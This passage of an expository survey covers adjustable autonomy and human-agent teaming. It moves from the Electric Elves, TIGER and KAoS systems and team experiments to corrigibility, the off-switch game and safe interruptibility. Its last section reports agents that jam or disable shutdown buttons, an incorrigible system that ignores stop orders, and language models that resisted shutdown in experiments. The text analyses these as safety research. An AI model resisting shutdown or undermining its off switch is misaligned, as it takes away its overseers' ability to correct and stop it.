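| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

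The enormous losses in the third column come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so they are not estimates of real harm. In the other columns, asking first helped a great deal when the user was in the office but made no difference for a large meeting when the user was away. Friday's strategies closely matched these predictions from the simpler model, except that Friday often postponed a meeting once or twice before asking.

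To test whether complex strategies were useful outside one office, Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 people and agents. The best strategy included more than one transfer of control in about 70% of cases. When waiting did very little harm, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, it did best to give that member a brief chance to decide and then decide alone. Longer strategies were useful mainly between these two extremes.

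The auctions showed that a calculated policy is sometimes unnecessary. Research meetings were much alike, so the best strategy hardly changed from one auction to the next. The researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided alone. In three recorded auctions, the original process closed bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time left, and the replacement would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left. The original reacted more to incoming bids, but the replacement did nearly the same job and was far easier to understand.

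The model treated each decision separately, although a user who receives ten questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. It also assumed that a user's answer was always correct. Finally, one Friday could not take into account that another was about to postpone the same meeting, which would have made the first Friday's question unnecessary.

### Rules that a supervisor writes

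People can instead specify in advance when an agent must ask. Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, took this approach at SRI International, a research institute in California. Their prototype, TIGER, controlled simulated trucks and helicopters that gathered information after a hurricane in Central America. One person supervised the agents, which could act alone unless a rule restricted them. The supervisor could change the rules while the agents worked.

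Myers and Morley defined several kinds of guidance. A permission requirement makes an agent get approval before taking a certain type of action, such as abandoning a high-priority survey. A consultation requirement passes a particular choice to the supervisor, such as where to set up a base. A strategy preference leaves the decision with the agent but steers it, for example by reserving helicopters for areas that will be inaccessible to trucks for more than a week. The supervisor could also set how often agents reported, how much detail they gave, and which events triggered a report.

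To enforce a permission requirement, the agent first ranked its possible plans as usual. It then checked the top plan against the rules and, if one applied, asked the supervisor for permission. If the supervisor refused, the agent moved on to the next plan until it found a permitted one or ran out. Myers and Morley described what happens after a yes or a no, but not if the supervisor never answers. The person writing a rule could partly guard against silence by adding a condition. In one of Myers and Morley's examples, an agent had to consult about the location of a base only while the agent was in radio contact.

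Rules can also have results that the person who set them did not intend. In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002), a supervisor has instructed the agents to take on any medical emergency involving more than five people. Such an emergency occurs while every vehicle is busy, so no agent has a usable plan for taking it on. The only plan left is to ignore it, which the rule prohibits. The agents have no permitted response, although the supervisor obviously wanted one of them to drop a less important job and help.

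Myers and Morley solved this by allowing an agent to interrupt its current task to free a vehicle. It could do so only if the task was not nearly finished, the new task had at least as high a priority, and a rule recommended the change. They also gave each rule a weight, and an agent scored a plan by adding the weights of the rules the plan satisfied and subtracting the weights of those it violated.

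These changes made the rules less blunt but the agent's choices harder to predict. Suppose a rule with weight 5 favours taking on an emergency, and two rules with weight 3 favour finishing the current survey. Taking on the emergency scores 5 − 6 = −1 and finishing the survey scores +1, so the agent continues the survey. A supervisor who remembered only the most heavily weighted rule would expect the opposite. To predict the choice correctly, the supervisor would have to know all the relevant rules, their weights and what each vehicle was doing.

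### Limits enforced from outside the agent

A rule helps people predict what an agent will do only if the agent obeys it. KAoS, a policy system from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, therefore enforced limits separately from the agent's own reasoning. In *Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications* (2004), Bradshaw, Acquisti and colleagues planned to use it for robots that would explore planetary surfaces with astronauts. They wanted policies to keep an unsupervised agent within set bounds even if its code was faulty, badly designed or malicious. Other policies would govern teamwork, so that developers did not have to program the same behavior into every robot.

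Klein and colleagues favoured this type of policy for making agents directable. It suits cases where a violation would be serious, because people can know what the agent cannot do without understanding or trusting its planning, as long as they know which policies are in force. The existing KAoS interface was for technical specialists, and Bradshaw and colleagues hoped to hide the policies from astronauts, who would seem to be giving the robot advice while the software created and deleted policies in the background. That would make a robot easier to direct, but an astronaut who did not know that a casual remark had become a standing rule might be surprised by its effects a week later.

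### Foreseeing what the agent will do

A user who sets a rule that Friday must ask before cancelling any meeting can be certain that it won't cancel one without asking. The rule also applies when the user is on a long flight and cannot answer, so six colleagues may be left waiting in a meeting room for a reply. A calculated policy would take the flight and the colleagues into account, but to predict what it will do, the user would need to know Friday's estimate of the user's location, how often it has already postponed the meeting, and how its designers weighed other people's time.

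The calculated policy can also respond to changes in unintuitive ways. When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for postponing a meeting, Friday's policy asked the user most often at intermediate values. When the penalty was low, mistakes mattered little, so Friday postponed meetings without asking. When it was high, Friday's calculations clearly favored not postponing. A user who knew only that the penalty had risen could not have predicted whether Friday would ask more or less often. Policies also changed abruptly at certain points. For instance, as the expected reply time increased, Friday went from asking in many states to asking in few over a fairly narrow range. At the settings used in the office, small changes mostly had little effect, but the researchers warned that other applications might be more sensitive.

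User constraints combined the two approaches, because Friday calculated only among the actions that people had allowed. Together, the ten constraints that users had written ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the meeting problem and made the calculation 28% faster. In the remaining states, Friday still had an average of about 2.5 actions to choose from, down from 3.3, so knowing the constraints helped users rule out some actions much more than it helped them predict Friday's choice.

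Experiments are needed to measure how much better people can predict an agent that follows rules. Bradshaw and colleagues proposed to measure predictability by how well people's forecasts of an agent's behaviour matched what it did, and controllability by how quickly an authorised person could start, stop or prevent an action. They were still planning those tests, and the Electric Elves team did not report asking users to forecast Friday's choices.

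## Experiments with human-agent teams: what more autonomy does when people cannot see the agent's plans

Jeffrey Bradshaw, who had worked on KAoS, later helped test how an agent's autonomy affects the people who work with it. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues asked people to play a computer game alongside a software agent at four levels of autonomy. The researchers expected each increase in autonomy to save people work but make the agent harder to follow. They predicted that at the highest level, the confusion would outweigh the saved work.

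### Blocks World for Teams

In the game, Blocks World for Teams, two players collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them to a drop zone in a set colour order. In this experiment, one player was a person and the other the agent. The players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room.

The person gave the agent orders. The agent carried them out without mistakes and remembered everything it had seen, but it reported only that it had finished a task. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out all other communication. They thought this was realistic because many working systems were just as opaque.

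| Level | What the person ordered | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single steps, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined steps, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a block of a given colour | Which room to search next |
| 4 | Completing the whole task | Which room to search, which colour to fetch and when to deliver it |

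People could use only the commands for the current level, so at level 4 they could not tell the agent to fetch a blue block. At the highest level, people therefore lost control as well as information, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The 24 participants were students at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. They practised first, then played once at each level. As autonomy rose, they found the agent less demanding to work with and gave it fewer commands. They also felt less aware of what it was doing and would do next. They agreed more about awareness than about effort. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement calculated from the published test statistics was about 0.69 for awareness and 0.48 for effort.

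The results for speed were inconclusive. Average times improved up to a point and then worsened, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). Duplicated work might add 30 seconds, while times varied by about 160 seconds from game to game. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that level 4 was not the fastest for 83% of participants, but the figure would be about 75% even if autonomy had no effect on speed, a difference of only two people in a group of 24.

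Participants' preferences were clearer. Fifteen thought their team had performed best at level 3, and only four chose level 4. Level 3 was also the level participants most wanted to play again, for reasons that included "predictable" and "automatic, but still have control". Some called the level 3 agent the "cleverest", although the level 4 agent could do more by itself.

### How autonomy can make a team worse

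If the next two colours are red and blue, a person at level 3 who orders the agent to find a blue block knows to look for a red one. At level 4, the agent may already be carrying a blue block when the person picks up another, so one of them has wasted a trip. Almost all such duplication occurred at level 4, the only level at which the agent chose colours itself. The agent also blocked the person from entering a room far more often at that level.

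The agent's rules were not hard to understand, since Johnson and colleagues had based them on the method that most human players used. But to predict the agent's next move, a person also needed to know which rooms it had searched and what it was carrying. At the lower levels, people knew much of this because they had given the orders. At level 4 they no longer had to give orders, so they lost this information, and nothing replaced it.

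The agent spent much less time idle at the higher levels of autonomy, but the teams did not finish significantly faster. An operator who judged the agent by how busy it was would have overestimated its contribution.

People playing together fill such gaps by talking. *RT4T*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a second experiment in which 12 people played in teams of two to eight and could speak freely. Typically, about 60% of what they said was about where blocks were or how far someone had got, although a team could finish without sharing any of this information. When the order of colours required closer coordination, progress updates became the most common kind of message.

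These conversations suggest giving the level 4 agent the ability to report what it has found and what it is carrying. The first experiment supports the claim that autonomy without communication causes coordination problems. But it did not include an agent that could do this, so it cannot show how many of those problems better communication would solve.

### A planner that was hard to steer

In an earlier study, *Task Characteristics and Intelligent Aiding* (2000), Lenox, Lewis and colleagues compared two agents that people could steer in different ways. They recruited 25 teams of three from two universities in Pittsburgh. Each member commanded a platoon in a simplified battlefield simulation, choosing vehicles and planning a route from a different starting point to a shared meeting point. Together, the team had to bring a required set of vehicles without using the same paths.

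Ten teams used an autonomous planner, which calculated the best route based on the terrain and the types of vehicle. Commanders could mark areas for it to avoid. Another ten teams used a cooperative planner. The commander sketched roughly where the route should go, and the software found the best route within that region. The remaining five teams drew their routes by hand, point by point, and a program checked whether the vehicles could follow them. After half an hour of training, each team had two 15-minute trials.

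Teams that used either planner found shorter routes, met earlier and used less fuel than teams that drew routes by hand. Individual routes were about equally good with either planner, so the more autonomous planner had no advantage even at the task it did mostly by itself.

The cooperative planner seemed better for the team's shared goals. In the harder trial, one commander had to bring slow vehicles that used a lot of fuel and arrive slightly late for the good of the team. Teams with the cooperative planner came closest to the best choice of vehicles, and those with the autonomous planner did slightly worse. Some teams that drew by hand failed to meet at all. In the easier trial, two commanders' shortest routes crossed, and users of the cooperative planner found slightly more efficient ways around the conflict.

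Lenox and colleagues suggested that sketching a route helped commanders notice how the route depended on their choice of vehicles, while those using the autonomous planner could treat the two decisions separately. The planner's users were also frustrated at having to arrange forbidden areas until the route went where they wanted, and often said they wished they could "just draw the route by hand". The planner took every constraint into account, but constraints were an awkward way to express a simple preference.

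These were pilot experiments, and the published results include no significance tests comparing the two planners. Lenox and colleagues left open whether the cooperative planner's advantage would hold for other agents and tasks.

### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues presented a design method that begins with interdependence, the ways in which people and agents rely on one another in a shared activity. They argued that earlier methods concentrated on how independent an agent should be. Their criticism covered the adjustable autonomy of Dorais and colleagues and the supervisor's guidance of Myers and Morley, because both dealt mainly with who should do or control each task.

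Some of this reliance is unavoidable, as when a robot that cannot open doors needs someone to open them. Other help is optional but useful, such as a remark that it has started to rain. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in a longer paper also called *Coactive Design*, argued that designers should plan for both kinds, and that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle the optional kind.

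The designer divides the job into steps and lists the abilities each step requires. For each ability, the designer gives one colour to whoever performs the step and another to each possible helper.

| Colour | Meaning for the performer | Meaning for the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
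| Orange | Can do only part of it | Must help for the step to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The designer then decides which kinds of help to support and works out how much observability, predictability and directability each one requires. Christoffersen and Woods had called for observability and directability so that people could see what automation was doing and redirect it. Coactive design applies all three properties to people as well as machines, so a robot may also need to observe and predict the operator.

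One worked example uses a robot from roboticist Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive through one. The row below includes the design requirements that follow from the ratings.

| Step | Ability | Robot performs | Person helps | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | Judge whether an obstacle is passable | Yellow | Yellow | The person can see the obstacle (observability). The robot reliably asks when it needs help (predictability). The answer changes what the robot does (directability). |

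Fong had the robot send a picture of the obstacle to a handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided alone, much as Friday did in Electric Elves.

The method calls for only enough of each property to support the chosen kinds of help. Johnson and colleagues warned that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The table makes the choice of help explicit, but it depends on the designer's estimates of what each participant can do. If the designer overestimates a participant's ability and marks it green, the table could hide the need for help.

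### The hose in the Virtual Robotics Challenge

In 2013, the group used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first stage of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the competition to encourage teams to develop robots for disaster response. Teams operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle, and connect a hose and turn on its valve. DARPA limited bandwidth to favour more autonomous robots and delayed communications by at least half a second.

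For the hose task, the interdependence table showed that the robot could not check its own grasp and did not always position its hand correctly. Even so, the team first recorded a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay. This gave the operator no chance to check the grasp, and the script failed often. The next version played one step at a time and displayed the upcoming action, but the operator still had to abandon the script if something went wrong. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

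The robot ran 50 scripts over the five hose runs, and half of them needed no intervention. In an average run, the operator paused the scripts nine times to check them and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts failed, but the team recovered each time.

The operator usually moved the robot's arms by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, which turned from green to red if the real arm could not reach that position. Commands to individual joints made up only 1% of arm commands, but Johnson and colleagues reported that three of the five runs would have failed without them. Removing rarely used controls to simplify the display would therefore have removed one that the operator needed.

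The team won with 52 of a possible 60 points to the runner-up's 39, although its robot fell 12 times. This shows that a closely supervised robot could win even under rules that favoured autonomy. But a competition cannot isolate the effect of a design method, and the winners had also worked hard to make the robot walk reliably.

The operator also had nothing else to do during these runs, which lasted at most 30 minutes each. A Mars crew with an hour a day to maintain a whole base could not check and correct an agent so often. A coactive design for such a crew would have to rely more on good reports and occasional, well-timed requests.

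### When people can see the agent's reasoning

Researchers use "transparency" to mean showing people how an automated system reaches its recommendations or what it predicts will happen. Recent experiments suggest that transparency helps people accept good advice more than it helps them catch bad advice.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. A program recommended one and was right 80% of the time. With low transparency, it showed how much weight it gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. With high transparency, it also showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had included. If it had left out rain, for example, its graph had no rain symbol, so an attentive participant could find the error.

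In the first experiment, 73 participants accepted correct advice 92% of the time with high transparency and 88% with low. With high transparency, they did not reject incorrect advice significantly more often, and their bias towards agreeing with the program increased. A second experiment with 88 participants also found no improvement in rejecting incorrect advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these results with those of their earlier experiments on the same kind of task. They found that high transparency improved accuracy, sped up correct decisions and reduced the workload that people reported. It also increased trust and the tendency to agree, and the gain in accuracy came from accepting correct advice. This benefit is limited for an operator whose main job is to notice when an agent is wrong.

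When the students could choose how much to see, they selected high transparency on only about 41% of missions, and about a fifth of them never selected it. Having the choice did not make them more accurate, and in one experiment it raised their reported workload.

A similar problem appeared with a language-model agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants could follow a detailed log of the agent's steps and take over the browser, but ten of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer.

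The researchers eventually built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. Across the studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

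The kind of information people get also matters. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions at sea. Participants did better when the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation did not help, possibly because a confidence score applies to only one recommendation, whereas a general explanation helps people anticipate many.

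Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI and found similarly mixed results. Transparency helped when people could interpret it and the system behaved consistently enough for them to learn what to expect. It did harm when it overloaded them or encouraged them to rely on the system too much. The review also describes research in which updates made an AI more accurate but the team less successful, because users had learned where the old version made mistakes. An operator may therefore reasonably prefer a slightly worse agent if they already know how it tends to fail.

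Even a clear display may not prepare someone to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of air traffic control in which the automation sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. People who worked with less automation dealt with the missed conflicts faster than those who worked with more. This supports Billings's argument that pilots need to stay involved as well as informed.

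### Small samples and simple tasks

Most of these experiments used students or other novices in simulations that lasted no more than a few hours. Operators who work with an agent for months might learn to predict it without much help. But practice may also make transparency more useful. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, high transparency did not affect accuracy in the first block of missions but improved it in the last.

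Johnson and colleagues called their evaluation initial and limited, but they expected its results to apply more widely because the results fitted research on human teams and the group's experience in field exercises. The small sample weakens the finding about speed more than the finding about awareness, on which participants largely agreed. A designer cannot use the game to estimate how much harm an opaque agent would do in a spacecraft or a data centre.

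A simple task can also make autonomy look less valuable than it is. Giving orders in the block game took only a few clicks, so the level 4 agent saved people little work. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), 28 participants directed robots through a brain interface, where giving commands takes much more effort. They reported the lowest workload with full automation and rated it more usable than the least automated level. The best level of autonomy therefore depends partly on how much effort it takes to give an order.

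Kargarnovin and colleagues found that people accepted more autonomy during routine, predictable work and preferred less when actions were uncertain or irreversible. An agent with a fixed level of autonomy would suit only some parts of a job that involves both kinds of work.

### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Researchers also disagree about whether "teammate" is the right word for a machine. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues defended the word for some machines in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021). They observed that a pilot will trust an autopilot with the aircraft but would probably be alarmed to fly a dangerous mission with a drone instead of a human wingman. The pilot can easily check what the autopilot is doing, but has to believe that the drone will help when needed. They argued that such close cooperation draws on social habits people evolved for working in groups, and that machines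 designed with those habits in mind could make joint work smoother.

One objection is that machines are still poor at what makes human teams effective. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026), a review of research on remotely operated ships and related fields, reports that human-machine teams score lower than all-human teams on coordinated awareness of a situation. It attributes this to the machines' failure to anticipate what others need, especially when something unexpected happens.

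The word may also encourage people to trust a machine too readily. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warned that agents that use natural language can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not they are competent. People who respond to such agents as colleagues may delegate work to them without evidence that the agents can do it.

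Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a study in which people trained to work with AI as a teammate performed better in the long term, and were more satisfied, than people trained to use it as a tool. They also cite cases in which adding an AI teammate made a team perform worse than an all-human one. The training may have helped because it taught people what to expect and how to coordinate. A designer could provide that kind of training without calling the machine a teammate.

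Coactive design avoids much of this dispute. For the robot at the obstacle, it requires that the person can see the obstacle, that the robot asks for help when it needs it, and that the person's answer changes what the robot does. Engineers can test all three without deciding whether the robot has intentions or loyalty. The word matters more when something goes wrong. An air force can discipline a human wingman who abandons a pilot, but if a drone does the same, the people who built, approved or commanded it are accountable.

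## The off-switch game and safe interruptibility: when an agent has reason to accept intervention

Controllers could disable Remote Agent with a single command, and NASA's engineers could suspend the water agent's control of any subsystem. Neither program had an incentive to prevent this. Remote Agent's planning took account of the state of the spacecraft but not of the people who might switch it off. A more general agent that chooses actions by how well they serve an objective, and can predict what its operators will do, might treat shutdown as an obstacle to that objective.

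Suppose the air agent earns a point for every hour in which the cabin air stays within limits, and its model of the habitat includes the engineer and the off switch. If it expects fewer points after a shutdown, disabling the switch raises its expected score, even if it has no survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote their co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some leading language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, although clearer instructions removed most of the resistance.

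### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used that word for an agent's willingness to cooperate with correction. They set four minimum conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
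4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

Tolerating correction and preserving the means of it are forms of controllability. Honesty and reporting a broken button belong to communicativeness.

Soares and colleagues studied the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, do nothing to prevent or cause a press, build other agents only if they also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. An obvious design gives the agent one reward for normal operation and another for shutting down after a press, but the second reward is hard to choose.

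In an example of our own, suppose normal operation is worth 10 points and the operator will press the button with probability one half. The agent can jam the button or press it itself, and either takes 1 point of effort.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Jam it | Press it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | Jam it |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 | Press it |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave it alone |

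The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward for shutting down is close to the value of normal operation, and that value changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, an idea from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). This method adjusts the shutdown reward so that the agent always expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. They proved that such an agent will shut down on command and will not give up any reward to change the probability of a press.

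The same indifference causes two problems. If the agent writes software to run heavy machinery, it will make no effort to ensure that the machinery responds to the button, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever goes wrong after a press. It may also "manage the news". Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5 points. But it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points if there is no press, and the adjustment gives it the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it expects 10 points with it and only 5 without it.

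Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the second problem. The first seemed harder, because nobody had specified how much effort an agent should divert from its normal goal to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. They concluded that even this small part of corrigibility remained unsolved.

### The off-switch game

Utility indifference can at best make an agent neutral about its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions that would give it a positive reason to keep the switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, it does not know exactly. Its only objective is to produce value for that person. It has three choices:

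- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for a value of *U*.
- It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action, for *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.

Write π(*U*) for the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*. The robot's incentive to defer is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

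Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

A perfectly rational person allows the action when it would do good and stops it when it would do harm. Deferring then keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and harm, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

This result depends on the person's decision carrying information about *U*. If the switch worked at random, deferring would give the robot a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and switching off, which cannot exceed the better of the two. A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from the person either, so even a small chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

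For a person who sometimes errs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where π′ is the slope of π and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the value of the action. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it equally often but at random. An autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool shows the balance tipping the other way. The car has little doubt about what it should do, the toddler's judgement is poor, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

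### How much error the agent should tolerate

A simpler version of the game, also our own, shows how quickly the incentive shrinks. The action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. The person makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case.

- Acting yields 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).
- Deferring yields 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*).

For *p* of at least one half, deferring is better only if *e* is below 1 − *p*.

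| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring, no errors | Value of deferring, 10% errors | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |

The agent's own guess is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so it defers only to someone who is wrong less often. As agents improve, they keep this reason to defer only if their operators improve too. But under supervisory monitoring, an operator who checks in for an hour a day is likely to make more mistakes about what the agent is doing.

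A worse potential outcome can restore the incentive to defer. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, an agent that is 95% sure of its action should still defer to a person who errs up to about 34% of the time. An agent that weighs harm correctly will therefore be more likely to ask before venting the cabin than before adjusting a fan.

Asking also has drawbacks, such as delay, that the original game leaves out. At *p* = 0.95, if the delay loses half a point, it cancels the benefit of deferring even to a perfect judge. Electric Elves took the same kind of loss into account when it decided whether to interrupt its users. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns a penalty to both asking and overseeing. When the agent asks and the person steps in, the correction has to be worth more than the two penalties combined.

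Designers can make an agent defer more by making it more uncertain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and that the loss from extra uncertainty was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent's model is wrong

The formula uses the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose an agent estimates *p* at 0.95 when it is actually 0.6, and correctly estimates that the person errs 10% of the time. It acts alone and averages 2 points, whereas deferring would have averaged 5. Overconfidence therefore gives an agent the least reason to accept an off switch in the situations where people most need one.

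Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a sharper case. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person values. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign in the system's reward function, so that it calculates 2 or 54 for the risky action. The faulty system can still learn something about what the person values from an order to stop, but it calculates that the risky action is better in both cases, so it ignores the order. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games. This averages 2.5 points per game across all games, more than the gains from the other 95% can offset.

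If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it does anything else. This raises the average result to 0.9. But the protection fails if the faulty system can foresee the shutdown and avoid the point where the order applies.

Carey concluded that a shutdown button should work even if the rest of the system has serious errors. He wanted a small, simple module, ideally with rigorously verified code, that could override everything else, and a system with no incentive to remove that module. A separate fault protection mechanism of this general kind could shut down Remote Agent. An incentive to remove the mechanism was not a problem with Remote Agent, but it remains difficult to prevent in an agent that can plan around its operators.

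Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of their game, in which the person is the agent's only source of information about *U*. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference as dependent on where the agent can get its information, as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

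### When the person knows less than the agent

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, which is rarely true of people who operate system management agents. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption but keeps a rational person and a shared objective.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent does not, but it knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

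| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The agent bypasses the person, even though the person is perfectly rational, because legacy code can do little harm and the person would have wrongly refused it on version 1.0.

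An agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed. Improving the person's information without making it complete can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues let the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit. The average result rose from 1 to 4/3, but the agent stopped asking about one of the two types of code. They also built games in which adding one message to those the agent could send changed its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

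Communicativeness and controllability can therefore conflict. A better status report may let an agent and its operator coordinate so well that the agent has less reason to wait for approval. In these games the shared payoff never gets worse, so it matters that the agent defers less only if the payoff omits something people care about. Garber and colleagues thought such omissions were likely in practice, but left open how often situations like their examples arise.

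### Interruptions during learning

Many agents learn the value of their actions by trial and error, and interventions can distort what they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and it gets no reward for that trip. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors even though its designers cared more about the boxes outside. Another robot might learn to disable its off button.

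Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. During the interruption, a fixed policy, such as stopping all movement, determines the agent's actions. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best with no further interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the agent has received a reward *r* and reached a new state *s*′. It then moves its estimate towards a target:

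- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the maximum over all possible next actions *a*′.
- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. When an interruption changes the agent's next action, Sarsa includes the forced action in its target, so it lowers its value estimates for the actions that led to the interruption. Q-learning's target uses the action with the highest estimated value, even when an interruption prevented the agent from taking it.

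Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses an agent that can stay in one state for 0.9 points a step, or move to another that gives 1 point a step but where interruptions force it to take an action that gives none. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 in total and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns to avoid the state where people interrupt it, while Q-learning learns to enter it. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action it would have chosen itself.

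The drawback of this property for operators is that a robot trained with Q-learning will keep going out in the rain, and someone will have to keep fetching it. The method removes the influence of interventions on learning, whereas in the off-switch game they are the agent's best evidence about what people want. Ignoring them during learning makes sense only if the reward function is already correct, which Orseau and Armstrong assume.

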